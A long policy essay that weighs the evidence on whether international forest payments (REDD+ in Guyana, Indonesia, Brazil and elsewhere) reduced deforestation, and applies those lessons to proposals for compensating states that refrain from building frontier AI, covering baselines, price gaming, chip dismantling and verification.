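In March 2023 the Amerindian Peoples Association, a national Indigenous advocacy group, complained to ART, which had issued the credits. The association argued that Guyana had submitted its proposal in December 2020, almost a year before the country began discussing its broader climate strategy with villages. It described the later meetings as information sessions that did not explain the risks or alternatives.

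It also disputed who could give consent. Under Guyana's Amerindian Act of 2006, a village with title makes decisions about its land at a general meeting. The government relied instead on the National Toshaos Council, an assembly of village heads that endorsed the strategy in July 2022 but owns no land. A village could refuse its share of the money, but its forest would still count towards the credits.

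ART rejected the complaint in May 2023. It concluded that the certification had followed the proper procedures and that the auditor had already considered nearly all the concerns. The exception was whether the council had the authority to consent on behalf of villages. ART did not decide that question because the association had raised it only after the audit, but said the next audit would consider it.

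The association appealed, then disagreed with ART over the terms of the appeal. In October 2023 it said ART was forcing it to withdraw (Kaieteur News, 2023). The association and its partners later described the outcome as a dismissal without review of the substance. They also criticised the planned appeal committee because two of its three members would have come from ART or its host organisation.

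The government called the association's claims about consultation "verifiably false" and said that no Indigenous community or elected leader had known of the complaint or supported it (Guyana High Commission in South Africa, *REJECTION OF APA's COMPLAINT TO ART TREES*). The vice-president's office said the association had in effect tried to stop money from reaching villages (NCN Guyana, *APA continued attempt to block carbon credits benefit for Amerindian villages fails*).

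ART's decision does not settle whether each village consented. Mongabay reports that every officially recognised village signed a letter joining the programme, which suggests that the villages wanted the money. But they had to sign to receive it, and the government had already included their forests. The association has the stronger case on prior consent, although it has not shown that most villages would have refused.

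The wider dispute over land continues. In Kaieteur News' *Indigenous leaders condemn exclusion from biodiversity talks, demand land rights* (2026), Alma Marshall, chair of the Upper Mazaruni District Council, said a land case had been pending for almost 28 years. Edward McGarrell, chair of another district council, said villages wait years for decisions on their land while miners get concessions within days or weeks.

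### Effects on local welfare

*Modest forest and welfare gains from initiatives for reduced emissions from deforestation* (Wunder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) combines 12 estimates of how REDD+ affected local people. It includes only studies that compared participants with an estimate of what would have happened without the programme. Income, consumption and assets improved by an average of 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.15. If household incomes in a district had a standard deviation of $1,000, a gain of 0.09 standard deviations would be $90.

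People did not report feeling better off. The average effect on how they rated their own wellbeing was −0.01, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wunder and colleagues suggest that the benefits fell short of expectations, especially after payments ended, and that some people may have given low ratings to protest unequal shares. Some groups lost out even where the average improved, and the review cites negative effects on women's wellbeing.

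Programmes that tailored benefits to different recipients produced larger welfare gains than those that gave everyone the same benefits. This is a reason to question flat payments, but there are so few estimates that the difference could have other causes.

The review also found that programmes often failed to enforce their conditions. Staff in Brazil and Peru tolerated breaches of land-use rules because they wanted to stay on good terms with communities. This may have protected poor families from losing income they relied on, but a family that expects to be paid regardless of what it does has no financial reason to avoid clearing forest.

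## Whether the payments reduced deforestation

Payments are unlikely to save much forest if nobody enforces their conditions, but clearing did fall for long periods in Brazil and Indonesia while those countries had agreements with Norway. Crediting the payments means claiming that clearing fell, that government policy made it fall, and that the promise of money produced the policy. Satellite maps can largely settle whether clearing fell. It is harder to tell whether policy was the cause, because beef prices, gold prices and the weather also affect forests. It is hardest to work out what a government would have done without the offer.

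Most research measures only the effect of a policy. A study can show that a ban on forest clearing reduced deforestation without explaining why the government imposed it. Guyana is a rare case in which researchers have tried to directly estimate the effect of a payment between governments.

### Guyana with and without the payment

Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt (2019), in *Evidence That a National REDD+ Program Reduces Tree Cover Loss*, applied the synthetic control method to the whole of Guyana. They combined several heavily forested countries with little clearing, including Suriname and Gabon, into a "synthetic Guyana" that had no agreement with Norway. Suppose Guyana and a weighted mix of two other countries each lost about 10,000 hectares of trees a year before the agreement. If the mix then loses 15,000 hectares a year and Guyana still loses 10,000, the agreement's estimated effect is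 5,000 hectares saved a year.

Researchers estimated that Norway's agreement with Guyana reduced tree cover loss by 35 per cent between 2010 and 2015, avoiding 12.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. Guyana's tree cover loss stayed fairly steady even as the price of gold rose steeply, and gold mining is the main cause of clearing there. Norway provided roughly $200 million in total, or about $16 per tonne avoided, which is three times the usual price.

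The choice of comparison countries could have inflated the estimate. The Local, a news site, reported that deforestation rose in Suriname while Norway's agreement with Guyana was in force. If miners moved there because Guyana had become stricter, the agreement would have increased deforestation in a comparison country, making Guyana look better. Roopsind told Mongabay, in *Guyana refutes findings that deforestation skyrocketed after REDD payments stopped* (2019), that his team had found no satisfactory way to measure this leakage.

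Tim Laing, an economist at the University of Brighton, praised the method but raised two other doubts. Miners had learned to extract more gold from each hectare, so a model based on mining profits could predict too much clearing. And little of Norway's money was spent inside Guyana during those years, so it was unclear how the programme could have reduced deforestation.

However, a payment can influence a government before anyone spends it. The researchers argued that Guyana's government had a reason to control prospectors because Norway's money was worth more to it than the revenue it could expect from gold. Norway's 2011 penalty rule, which could cost Guyana thousands of dollars for each extra hectare cleared, makes this plausible. But small-scale gold mining caused more than four-fifths of the clearing, so a convincing account would also have to include the rules or patrols that restrained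 the miners. Andrew Hook of the University of Sussex found that the political aims of a few elite actors shaped Guyana's REDD+ policy throughout, according to REDD-Monitor's *REDD in Guyana* (2019).

The years after the agreement expired don't provide a clear second test of the payments, because it is disputed whether deforestation rose. Tree cover loss more than doubled, and in 2016 it exceeded the loss in synthetic Guyana. Roopsind suspected that the end of the payments was partly responsible. Guyana's forestry commission denied that deforestation had risen. It said that the Maryland data used in the study included trees killed by a severe El Niño, and that its own sharper images showed clearing had stayed low.

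Both sources show that loss was low again in 2018, when the official deforestation rate was 0.051 per cent. If the end of the payments had removed the government's reason to restrain miners, loss should have stayed high, so the weather seems the better explanation. Norway also still had money to release to Guyana in 2019, so the payments did not clearly end in 2015. The rebound is therefore weak evidence that the payments had worked.

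### Indonesia's moratorium

Indonesia's moratorium on new forest licences is easier to study because it covered only some land. A simple comparison would still be misleading, because the protected forest was higher up, farther from roads and less wanted by companies. Groom, Palmer and Sileci (2022), in *Carbon emissions reductions from Indonesia’s moratorium on forest concessions are cost-effective*, divided the country into 144-hectare squares. They paired squares inside the moratorium with squares outside that had similar slopes, distances to roads and past forest cover, a technique called matching.

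Groom and his colleagues then compared the change in forest loss inside the moratorium with the change outside it, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose that yearly loss inside the moratorium rises from 1.0 to 1.2 hectares per square after 2011, while loss in the matched squares rises from 1.5 to 2.0. Loss rose by 0.2 inside and 0.5 outside, so the moratorium seems to have saved 0.3 hectares per square a year. If the gap between the two groups was already growing by 0.1 before 2011, the estimate falls to 0.2. They preferred a version with this correction, because without it they found effects in years before the moratorium existed.

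By 2018 the moratorium had saved 117,000 to 150,000 hectares of forest on dry land, less than one hectare per square. This avoided 68 to 87 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, worth $339 million to $435 million at $5 a tonne. Norway had agreed to pay $56 million. The team found no effect on peatland forest, although more than half of Norway's payment was for avoided peat fires and decay. It also found no sign that clearing had shifted to land just outside the moratorium's boundaries.

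The official result for 2017, 11.2 million tonnes, is close to the study's yearly average of 10.4 to 13.0 million tonnes, which includes roots. This may be luck, because officials compared a single year with the average for 2006 to 2016, so lower emissions caused by a wet year or low palm oil prices would also have counted as a success. The reduction may not last, since the area under the moratorium was still losing forest, only more slowly.

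The effect was small partly because much of the land was already protected. *Reconciling Oil Palm Expansion and Climate Change Mitigation in Kalimantan, Indonesia* cites research showing that only a quarter of the moratorium area gained new legal protection. District governments, which issued many of the licences, had no agreed share of Norway's money. Some reclassified forest land so that the moratorium no longer covered it, and companies often received licences for it afterwards.

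The study measures the moratorium's effect, not Norway's influence on it. But the moratorium was a condition of the 2010 letter of intent, and Indonesia imposed it the following year. No other case here links a promise of money to a specific policy so clearly. The link is weaker for later years, because Indonesia kept the moratorium even though Norway had paid only a small part of what it had offered.

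A newer study of East Kalimantan, which sold 22 million tonnes of emission reductions to the World Bank, found less evidence that the payments worked. Chervier, Nofyanza and colleagues (2026), in *Who gets credit for reduced deforestation?*, compared the province with a synthetic control built from other areas. They found no statistically significant effect on deforestation or degradation between 2019 and 2024, or in the two years before, when officials might have acted in anticipation. A second method, which compared the province with its own past instead, found reductions early in the period, but they did not last.

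Chervier and colleagues think national reforms after 2015 explain the decline, since clearing fell across Indonesia. Their main comparison is between provinces, so it cancels out anything that affected all of them equally. It is evidence against the provincial programme having reduced clearing, but if foreign money helped bring about the national reforms, the comparison would not show that effect.

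### Brazil's fall began before the Amazon Fund

The Amazon Fund cannot have started the fall in Brazil's deforestation. The government launched its action plan against deforestation in 2004, four years before the agreement with Norway, and clearing fell by nearly 85 per cent in less than a decade. *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2019) examines a central part of the plan, the use of DETER satellite alerts to direct inspectors.

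Inspectors go where people are clearing the most, so simply comparing fines with clearing would give the wrong answer. The three economists used cloud cover to get round this. DETER cannot detect clearing under cloud, so a municipality with a cloudy year gets fewer alerts and fewer visits, for reasons unrelated to how much its ranchers want to clear. After allowing for other effects of the weather, they estimated that halving enforcement would increase clearing by 44 per cent. In an earlier version of the paper, *Command and Control*, they estimated that clearing from 2007 to 2011 was 75 per cent lower than it would have been without fines.

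Norway's forest initiative helped to fund the 2019 research, although the findings give the credit to Brazilian inspectors.

Picchetti (2026) re-tested this result in *Randomization Inference for Dynamic Causal Effects in Short Panels with Autoregressive Instruments*, because a municipality that is cloudy one year tends to be cloudy the next, which can make it hard to separate the effects of enforcement in different years. Correcting for this reduced the estimated effect of each extra fine from about 5 per cent of the following year's clearing to just under 4 per cent. One test ruled out a zero effect. A more conservative test did not, but it often missed real effects in Picchetti's simulations. A variant using state averages also failed to rule out zero. The effect faded after about two years, so a government that stops enforcing cannot rely on past fines for long.

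Other policies supported enforcement. From 2007 the environment ministry published a blacklist of the municipalities that cleared the most forest. Landholders there who broke environmental law could lose subsidised farm credit and face embargoes on their products. To leave the list, a municipality had to have at least 80 per cent of its rural properties on a land register. *Green Finance and Deforestation Reduction in Brazil* (André and Ramos-Tallada, 2025) cites studies that found that blacklisting, land registration and protected areas reduced deforestation. Other studies it cites found that credit conditions and the prices of beef and soya also affected clearing.

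The soya moratorium probably explains a modest share of the reduction in clearing. Brazil cleared about 114,500 square kilometres less forest from 2006 to 2015 than it would have at its average rate for 1996 to 2005. Heilmayr's team attributed 18,000 square kilometres of avoided clearing to the moratorium, which would be about a sixth of that reduction, with a range from a twelfth to a quarter.

Nobody can reliably say how much of the rest each cause explains, because the causes affect one another. A fine is more threatening to a rancher who may also lose his loan, and every rule is easier to enforce when beef prices are low. But apart from prices, all of these causes were Brazilian decisions or agreements between companies, and the main ones either began before Norway's money arrived or did not depend on it.

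### Projects the Amazon Fund paid for

The fund could still have saved forest through its grants. André and Ramos-Tallada tested this with data on 760 municipalities from 2002 to 2020. Their model lets clearing, grants, enforcement and farm output each depend on the past values of all the others. If, after grants arrive, clearing tends to fall more than enforcement and farm output would predict, the extra fall counts as an effect of the grants.

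They found that the grants significantly reduced deforestation, at a cost of only €0.40 to €1.10 a tonne. The most efficient projects were for land-use planning. Non-governmental organisations often ran these to strengthen Indigenous communities in protected areas. Projects for monitoring and land registration also made the environmental agencies' work easier.

The low cost per tonne is a reason for caution. By May 2021 the fund had paid out $534 million, or about €450 million. At those costs, that would have prevented between 400 million and 1.1 billion tonnes of emissions, which is a lot for 102 projects. Municipalities often received grants when the federal government was also giving them more attention. André and Ramos-Tallada use fines and blacklisting as proxies for that attention, but acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the fund's effect from that of government policy.

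Correa et al. (2020) studied one project in Alta Floresta, a municipality in Mato Grosso, by comparing the municipality with a weighted mix of other blacklisted ones. The project increased land registration and may have raised honey and milk production, but it had no clear effect on deforestation. Deforestation there was already low, so the project could prevent little.

Official evaluations are more positive. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, reports that studies by the German agencies GIZ and KfW agree that the fund has successfully supported measures against deforestation. Neither agency is independent of the fund, since GIZ has advised it and KfW has paid Germany's contributions into it.

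### The average effect across 32 studies

In their review of 32 studies, Wunder and colleagues combined 26 estimates of the effect on forests. The average effect was 0.08 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.11. If forest loss in a group of similar places averaged 1 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a programme with the average effect would reduce the loss to 0.84 per cent.

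This effect is about as large as that of other conservation tools. The estimate may be slightly too high, because the team found signs that journals were more likely to publish positive results. Effects were larger where the threat to the forest was greater, and where programmes chose land for its carbon or its risk of clearing. All the programmes that chose land in this way were in Latin America, so the region might explain part of their larger effects.

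Projects that called themselves REDD+ did about as well as public programmes that pay for several environmental benefits, including forest carbon. A difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance 57 per cent of the time. Most of the public programmes, such as Costa Rica's, pay landholders, so the comparison is weak evidence about foreign payments to governments. The review had only a few studies of those payments. The effects in Guyana, Indonesia and the Brazilian state of Amazonas were all positive, but those in Indonesia and Amazonas were very small.

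Private projects can also save some forest and still sell far too many credits. *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* (2022) compared 40 projects with matched forest elsewhere and found 47 per cent less deforestation in the projects' first five years, although the areas saved were small. *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 44 projects whose developers had defended their credits by saying that their sites faced unusual threats. It concluded that hidden local threats were unlikely to account for all the excess credits.

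### The randomised trial in Uganda

The best evidence that payments can change behaviour comes from Uganda. In a trial published in 2017, Seema Jayachandran and colleagues randomly chose which villages would be offered payment for keeping trees. Because the two groups of villages differed only by chance, the researchers could compare them directly, without constructing a synthetic village or guessing at a baseline.

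Rethink Priorities reports that 32 per cent of eligible people enrolled, that enrolment reduced their forest loss by 88 per cent, and that forest loss across the villages fell by 54 per cent. If only the people who enrolled changed their behaviour, they would otherwise have cleared almost twice as much forest as the average landholder. This is encouraging because the usual worry is that payments attract people who were not going to clear anything.

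Attaching conditions to payments also seems to matter. *A global evaluation* contrasts the Ugandan result with another African trial, where unconditional payments to households did not reduce deforestation.

After such schemes end, clearing tends to resume. Wunder's team found three follow-up studies, in Uganda, Colombia and Brazil. In these, people generally returned to roughly their old rate of clearing but did not clear extra land to catch up. If a scheme saves 100 hectares a year for two years and clearing then returns to its old rate, the forest is still 200 hectares larger than it would have been. CIFOR-ICRAF describes a worse possibility, in which former participants clear faster than before until the gain is gone.

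The trial is a poor guide to payments between governments. A Ugandan landholder who accepts the money only has to leave his own trees alone, whereas a president has to get inspectors, governors, ranchers and miners to act, some of whom lose money or votes, and a successor may drop the policy. The landholders who enrolled evidently found the offer worth taking, but Norway's $1 billion, spread over the land in Indonesia's moratorium, came to a tiny fraction of what even cheap farmland is worth. Researchers can also randomise among many villages, while no donor has chosen its partner countries at random.

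### What the payments may have added

Supporters of the payments can concede that $5 a tonne was always less than a rancher could earn by clearing the forest, and still argue that the money influenced politics. In their view, a foreign offer strengthens an environment minister's case against an agriculture minister, and a written agreement makes a policy embarrassing to drop. Indonesia's moratorium is the best example, because it was in the agreement before it was in Indonesian law. Norway also paid for Guyana's forest monitoring system, and the Amazon Fund paid for land registers and firefighting that Brazilian agencies use to enforce the law. The benefits of such help could outlast any one year's payment, so a study that looks for a change in clearing when the money arrives would miss most of them.

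A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that clearing would have been much higher without the payments. Norway chose Brazil after clearing there had fallen by more than half, and its money did not prevent clearing from rising again under Bolsonaro. Clearing in Indonesia reached its record low before Norway paid for any reduction in emissions. The World Bank paid for emission reductions in a province that did no better than its synthetic control.

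Sceptics have much the stronger case on Brazil's first decline in deforestation. Supporters have a better case on Indonesia's moratorium, although the forest it saved was a tiny share of the area it covered. The evidence from Guyana could support either side until someone shows how the government restrained its miners.

To decide between them, researchers would have to compare both the policies and the forests of governments that received an offer with those of similar governments that did not. If both groups hired inspectors and refused licences at the same rate, the payments rewarded what governments would have done anyway. The offers would also have to be unrelated to the governments' plans, because donors prefer partners who are already succeeding. A buyer that cannot fund every applicant could achieve this by drawing lots to decide who gets a contract first. LEAF, for example, lists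 28 eligible proposals but has signed five purchase agreements.

Even that test would detect only a large effect. Suppose a buyer offered contracts to 14 of 28 jurisdictions, and that changes in clearing varied between jurisdictions with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The margin of error for the difference between the two groups would be:

1.96 × 30 × √(1/14 + 1/14) ≈ 22 percentage points

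If the offers reduced clearing by 15 per cent, the researchers could easily mistake the effect for chance. Averaging several years of clearing would narrow the margin of error, but half the applicants would have to wait that long for a contract.

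## Paying states not to build frontier AI: the seller, the baseline and the price

Several governments have received forest payments, so researchers can argue over whether the payments worked. No government appears to have paid another to stay out of frontier AI, and by December 2026 the idea existed only in proposals, most of which offered AI instead of cash.

### Proposals for rewarding restraint

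*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) is a broad survey published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It uses "benefit-sharing" for efforts to widen other countries' access to the gains from AI. A country can share the resources for building AI, such as chips and data, or access to finished systems, or money. Many of the reasons for sharing that the survey discusses concern poverty and national independence, but two of its suggestions resemble REDD+. A state could receive benefits on condition that it joins a safety agreement. Or a leading state could promise a lagging one enough of its gains that the lagging state does better by cutting its own AI investment than by entering a risky race.

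*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that member states share benefits, regulate their own frontier AI, and together keep advanced chips and cloud computing from states that refuse to join. The benefits would compensate members for accepting these rules, and could include cash, cheap access to models, or computing capacity reserved for running them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) also makes access to advanced chips the main reason to join. Both proposals are modelled on nuclear governance. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states gave up nuclear weapons and kept the right to nuclear power, which the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* describes as a kind of compensation.

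In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone, published a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the leading edge in August 2025. Members could own and make AI chips under inspection, while non-members could not buy them. The draft calls this a "positive incentive to join". MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which covers all fifteen articles, mentions no cash for joining, but it does mention sanctions and, as a last resort, military action against facilities that are developing superintelligence. A state that stayed out would therefore risk much more than a country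 that refuses to join REDD+, which loses only the payment.

These offers differ in how much they change the balance of power between the two sides. Money or monitored use of a model usually changes it little. A vote on how the other country develops its most advanced systems, or technology that strengthens the recipient's armed forces, amounts to sharing power. The distinction is not sharp, since a large payment that nobody can take back also makes a state more powerful. A state with no AI industry might settle for benefits such as money or model access, but one that gave up a serious programme might insist on a share of the power, because it would have to fear that its partner would later become strong enough to break the deal without consequences.

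In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Christoph draws on climate policy but doesn't propose paying anyone directly for restraint. A regulator would cap the total compute for high-stakes training runs, and developers would buy and trade permits to use it. Developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits. Some of the auction revenue could pay for auditors and testing in poorer countries. Christoph concedes that compute is not the same as harm, that carbon markets suffered from surplus permits and questionable offsets, and that developers might split a large training run into pieces to stay below the threshold. Surplus permits resemble an inflated reference level, because a developer given more permits than it would ever have used can sell the excess without changing what it does.

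### Three possible sellers

The value of a forest payment depends on how much forest would have been cleared without it. The AI proposals contain little about the equivalent question of what a state would have built without the offer, so we can only infer how the forest problems would carry over to AI. Suppose a buyer offers $1 billion to each of three states. The chances in the table are invented.

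| Seller | Chance of building a frontier system anyway | Likely answer | Cost per system prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with frontier developers | 95% | no | no sale |
| State with a funded plan | 20% | perhaps | $5 billion |
| State with neither | 1% | yes | $100 billion |

The state that is easiest to pay is the one whose promise is worth least.

**A state with frontier developers.** The buyer hardly needs a forecast for the United States or China, because construction is already under way in both. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were on American soil in May 2025, and it expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on such clusters in 2026. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) put expected spending on AI infrastructure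 in 2025 at over $300 billion for American companies and nearly $100 billion for China.

Additionality is therefore easy to establish, but it is hard to see who could afford to pay. By its own count, Norway has contributed about $1.2 billion to Brazil's forests since 2008, less than the American companies are spending on average each day. Paying states not to build frontier AI would also only delay it. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. A gap of a few months can close quickly, so a buyer would need a new estimate before agreeing on a price.

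The U.S. and China are each more likely to hold back in return for the other's restraint than for money from anyone. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

**A state with a funded plan.** Dennis and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were among those pursuing frontier capabilities. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of the *Blueprint*, mid-sized economies that pooled their existing and planned computing capacity would probably have enough to produce frontier models within a few years, but keeping up after that would probably take much more investment. A state could therefore fund and complete a genuine plan and still produce a model that is no longer at the frontier.

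A buyer could ask for evidence that a government meant to build a system, such as an approved budget, paid chip orders, a power supply and a staff of experienced engineers. The government would still know more than the buyer about whether it would succeed, and that affects who accepts the offer. Suppose two states have identical plans for a system worth $10 billion. The first privately puts its chance of success at 60 per cent, so the plan is worth $6 billion to it. The second puts its chance at 10 per cent, so the plan is worth $1 billion. If the buyer offers each state $2 billion, only the second accepts. The buyer has then paid $2 billion to remove a 10 per cent chance, which works out at $20 billion per system prevented.

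**A state with neither developers nor a plan** is in the position Guyana was in when it had almost no deforestation to reduce. It can argue, with some justification, that its past is a poor guide to its future. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a state with a hundredth of the computation needed for today's level could reach it in a little over four years. The frontier would have moved by then, so the buyer has to decide whether it is worried about a fixed level of danger, in which case many more states will eventually have something to sell, or about who leads, in which case most never will.

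In the meantime, a payment to such a state would buy other things, such as its support for the rules, its refusal to host foreign developers, or inspectors' access to its data centres. These may be worth having, but the buyer should price them as services and not as avoided AI systems.

### How a state could raise its price

A government with forests can raise its reference level by choosing which years to average. One with an AI programme could do so by announcing plans for a bigger data centre, without ordering anything. If a buyer pays $2,000 a year for each planned chip that a state does not use for frontier training, a government that announces a data centre with 100,000 chips can claim $200 million a year, and one that announces 200,000 chips can claim $400 million.

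The buyer could count only chips that the state has bought, but the payment would then work as a discount on AI chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,000 each. Over a five-year contract, the state would earn $10,000 per chip, almost a third of that price, for using its chips only to run existing models, which it might have wanted to do anyway. A buyer that hoped to slow AI would be helping the state acquire hardware that it could use for frontier training when the contract ended.

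Spending money on a programme also raises the lowest price at which a state would abandon it. If a system would cost $10 billion to build and bring in $11 billion, a government that has spent nothing gives up $1 billion by stopping. Once it has spent the $10 billion on hardware that could earn only $7 billion in other uses, stopping costs it $4 billion, and the buyer has to pay four times as much for the same restraint. Similarly, the owner in Harstad's model builds a road to make the threat of logging more credible. Buyers therefore have a reason to make an offer before the chips arrive, although the evidence of a serious programme is weakest then.

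### Cut-off dates, flat payments and dismantling

A buyer could refuse to count anything that a state announced or bought after a fixed date. The date would have to be in the past, because a future one would start a rush to buy. Even a past date works for only a few years, which is how long AI chips typically last, according to Scher and colleagues. A buyer still relying in 2032 on a count from January 2026 would be paying for chips that the state would have retired anyway. If the buyer moves the date forward, governments will expect it to do so again and buy chips in preparation.

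Paying every non-builder the same amount would remove the need for a baseline, as the Tropical Forest Forever Facility does for forests. A government would gain nothing by announcing a programme, because it would receive the same sum without one. Paying 190 governments $100 million a year each would cost $19 billion a year. Nearly all of this would go to states that were never going to build a frontier system, and any state that expected to earn more than $100 million a year from its own programme would turn the money down. A flat payment would be more useful for winning broad support for a plan such as O'Keefe's, which needs many countries to cooperate in keeping chips from non-members.

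When a buyer pays for verified dismantling, it can see what it has bought. The draft treaty already provides for inspectors to oversee and certify the destruction of unwanted chips. But the price is hard to set. Suppose a new chip costs $31,000 and a three-year-old one is worth $8,000. If the buyer pays $15,000 for each chip destroyed, states will hand over their old chips and put the money towards replacements. If it pays $35,000, they can profit by buying new chips to destroy.

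Both problems disappear if the state also accepts a cap on its total stock. A state with 100,000 chips could agree to destroy 40,000 and never own more than 60,000. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 similarly limited warships and required dozens of existing ones to be scrapped. For states with large data centres, dismantling under a cap seems the soundest of these remedies, because it gives them the least room to invent plans. A state that never bought chips would get nothing from it, and could complain, as forest countries with little clearing have done, that the money goes to those who caused the problem.

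### What a state gives up

Unlike farmland, a country's right to develop frontier AI has no market price, so a buyer would have to estimate its value from forecasts of economic growth. Economists disagree widely on these forecasts. Dennis and colleagues cite some who expect AI to raise growth modestly and others who think much larger effects are possible.

A country with a national income of $500 billion would gain $5 billion a year if AI raised that income by 1 per cent, and $100 billion if AI raised it by 20 per cent. The country would lose only part of this by not building its own models, since it could buy AI services from abroad, as most countries already do. If a tenth of the gain depends on building models at home, restraint would cost between $500 million and $10 billion a year. Estimates of the income lost by not clearing land would seldom span so wide a range, and the figure of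 a tenth is also a guess. Under a treaty that stopped frontier development everywhere, the country would give up the whole benefit of future systems, though it could keep using existing ones.

The price also depends on how long the promise lasts. At the low estimate of $500 million a year and a 10 per cent discount rate, five years of restraint would cost the country about $1.9 billion in present value, and permanent restraint $5 billion. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that it is still unclear which conditions should end such limits. Until negotiators settle this, a seller cannot know how long a commitment it is selling.

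The price could be lower than these figures suggest, because a state that lost control of a dangerous AI system could be among its first victims, whereas a rancher who clears a forest bears very little of the climate damage. A government that took this risk seriously might want little or no money to stop, provided others stopped too, while one that dismissed it would want full compensation. Two states with the same chips and prospects could therefore ask very different prices, and convincing a government of the danger might cost less than compensating it.

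A state that gives up frontier AI may lose more than income. It may want the technology for its armed forces, or so that a foreign government cannot cut off something its economy depends on. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal, but such a threat is closer to a penalty than to a payment.

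Because power is relative, the price of a state's restraint depends on who else stops. Suppose two rivals each expect to earn $100 billion from frontier AI, and each would pay $500 billion to avoid falling behind the other. Either would need $600 billion to stop alone, but only $100 billion if both stopped, because neither would fall behind. This has no close parallel in forests, since Brazil does not become weaker than Indonesia by clearing less land. Paying states one at a time, as Norway did with forest countries, could therefore be the most expensive way to buy restraint from AI rivals.

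The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a different way to deal with the loss of power. In this scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, developers make all AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier while everyone delays superintelligence until 2040. States accept a common limit, so none has to be paid to stay behind, but if the limit fails, far more of them are close to the frontier.

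### Payment in AI access

Cash is the most flexible payment, as Dennis and colleagues note, because the recipient can spend it on anything, including AI. Access to AI may be cheaper for the buyer to provide and more attractive to a government that fears being left out. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, came close to proposing this exchange when it recommended that the American government support access to AI applications "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute", meaning countries' own capacity for frontier AI (CNAS 2025).

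The forms of payment differ in what happens when someone breaks the deal:

| Payment | If the seller starts building | If the buyer stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cash | seller keeps past payments | seller loses future income |
| Use of a model over the internet | buyer can cut off access | seller loses a service its economy may rely on |
| Chips or a copy of the model | seller keeps them and can build with them | seller still has them |

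O'Keefe warns about the last case, in which a state leaves the agreement and keeps the chips or models it received. Access over the internet avoids that problem because the buyer can cut it off, but this is also a risk for the seller. Dennis and colleagues point out that a country that has planned around promised benefits could end up more vulnerable if the provider withdraws them. Yearly cash exposes both sides to less risk, which may be a reason to prefer it even where access is cheaper.

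Even access that a buyer can cut off may help a state develop its own AI while it lasts. Developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American development would also slow China, partly because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil from. By the same reasoning, a state that received the best available model as a reward for not building its own would be better placed to start building one.

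Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which sharing technology makes a race more likely. For example, a lagging state might have a 10 per cent chance of winning a race worth $100 billion, at a cost of $8 billion. Its expected gain from racing is $2 billion, so benefits worth $3 billion should persuade it to stay out. But if those benefits include technology that doubles its chance of winning, its expected gain rises to $12 billion, and the payment has given it more reason to compete. Medical or farming applications would be safer to share than general-purpose models or chips, but they give an ambitious government less of what it wants.

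Access can serve as a payment only if a state cannot get it without making the promise. A government that can buy advanced chips has little reason to give up a frontier programme for them. American policy has been moving towards selling access without that promise. *A Strategy of Extraction*, a commentary from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, accuses the Trump administration of "auctioning access to the highest bidder". In January 2026 the administration lifted its ban on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China and set a 25 per cent export tax on any sales, according to The Washington Times. By May the two countries had not completed a sale, and the American commerce secretary blamed Chinese policy.

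## Paying states not to build frontier AI: verification, leakage and resumption

Forest protection can be measured in hectares, which anyone with satellite images can count. Frontier AI has no such obvious unit, so a buyer who pays a state not to build it has to decide what to count. The state also has to let someone check.

### Chips, data centres, training runs or capability

Hardware is the easiest thing to see, but the buyer is really worried about what AI systems can do.

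| Unit | What an outsider can check | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | factory output, sales records and locations | hard for new chips, easier for chips sold years ago |
| Large data centres | buildings, cooling equipment and power supply | hard to hide, but a count ignores what the chips are doing |
| Training runs | little without access to the site or its records | depends on how well inspectors can test those records |
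| Capability | test results, given access to the model | easy if the developer runs the tests |

Forest buyers have a similar problem, because they want to pay for tonnes of carbon but satellites measure hectares. They can convert hectares to tonnes because a hectare of forest holds about the same amount of carbon from year to year. The conversion from chips to capability changes quickly. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as in the trend mentioned earlier, then after three years a state with the same number of chips could train a model that would have needed 27 times as many at the start.

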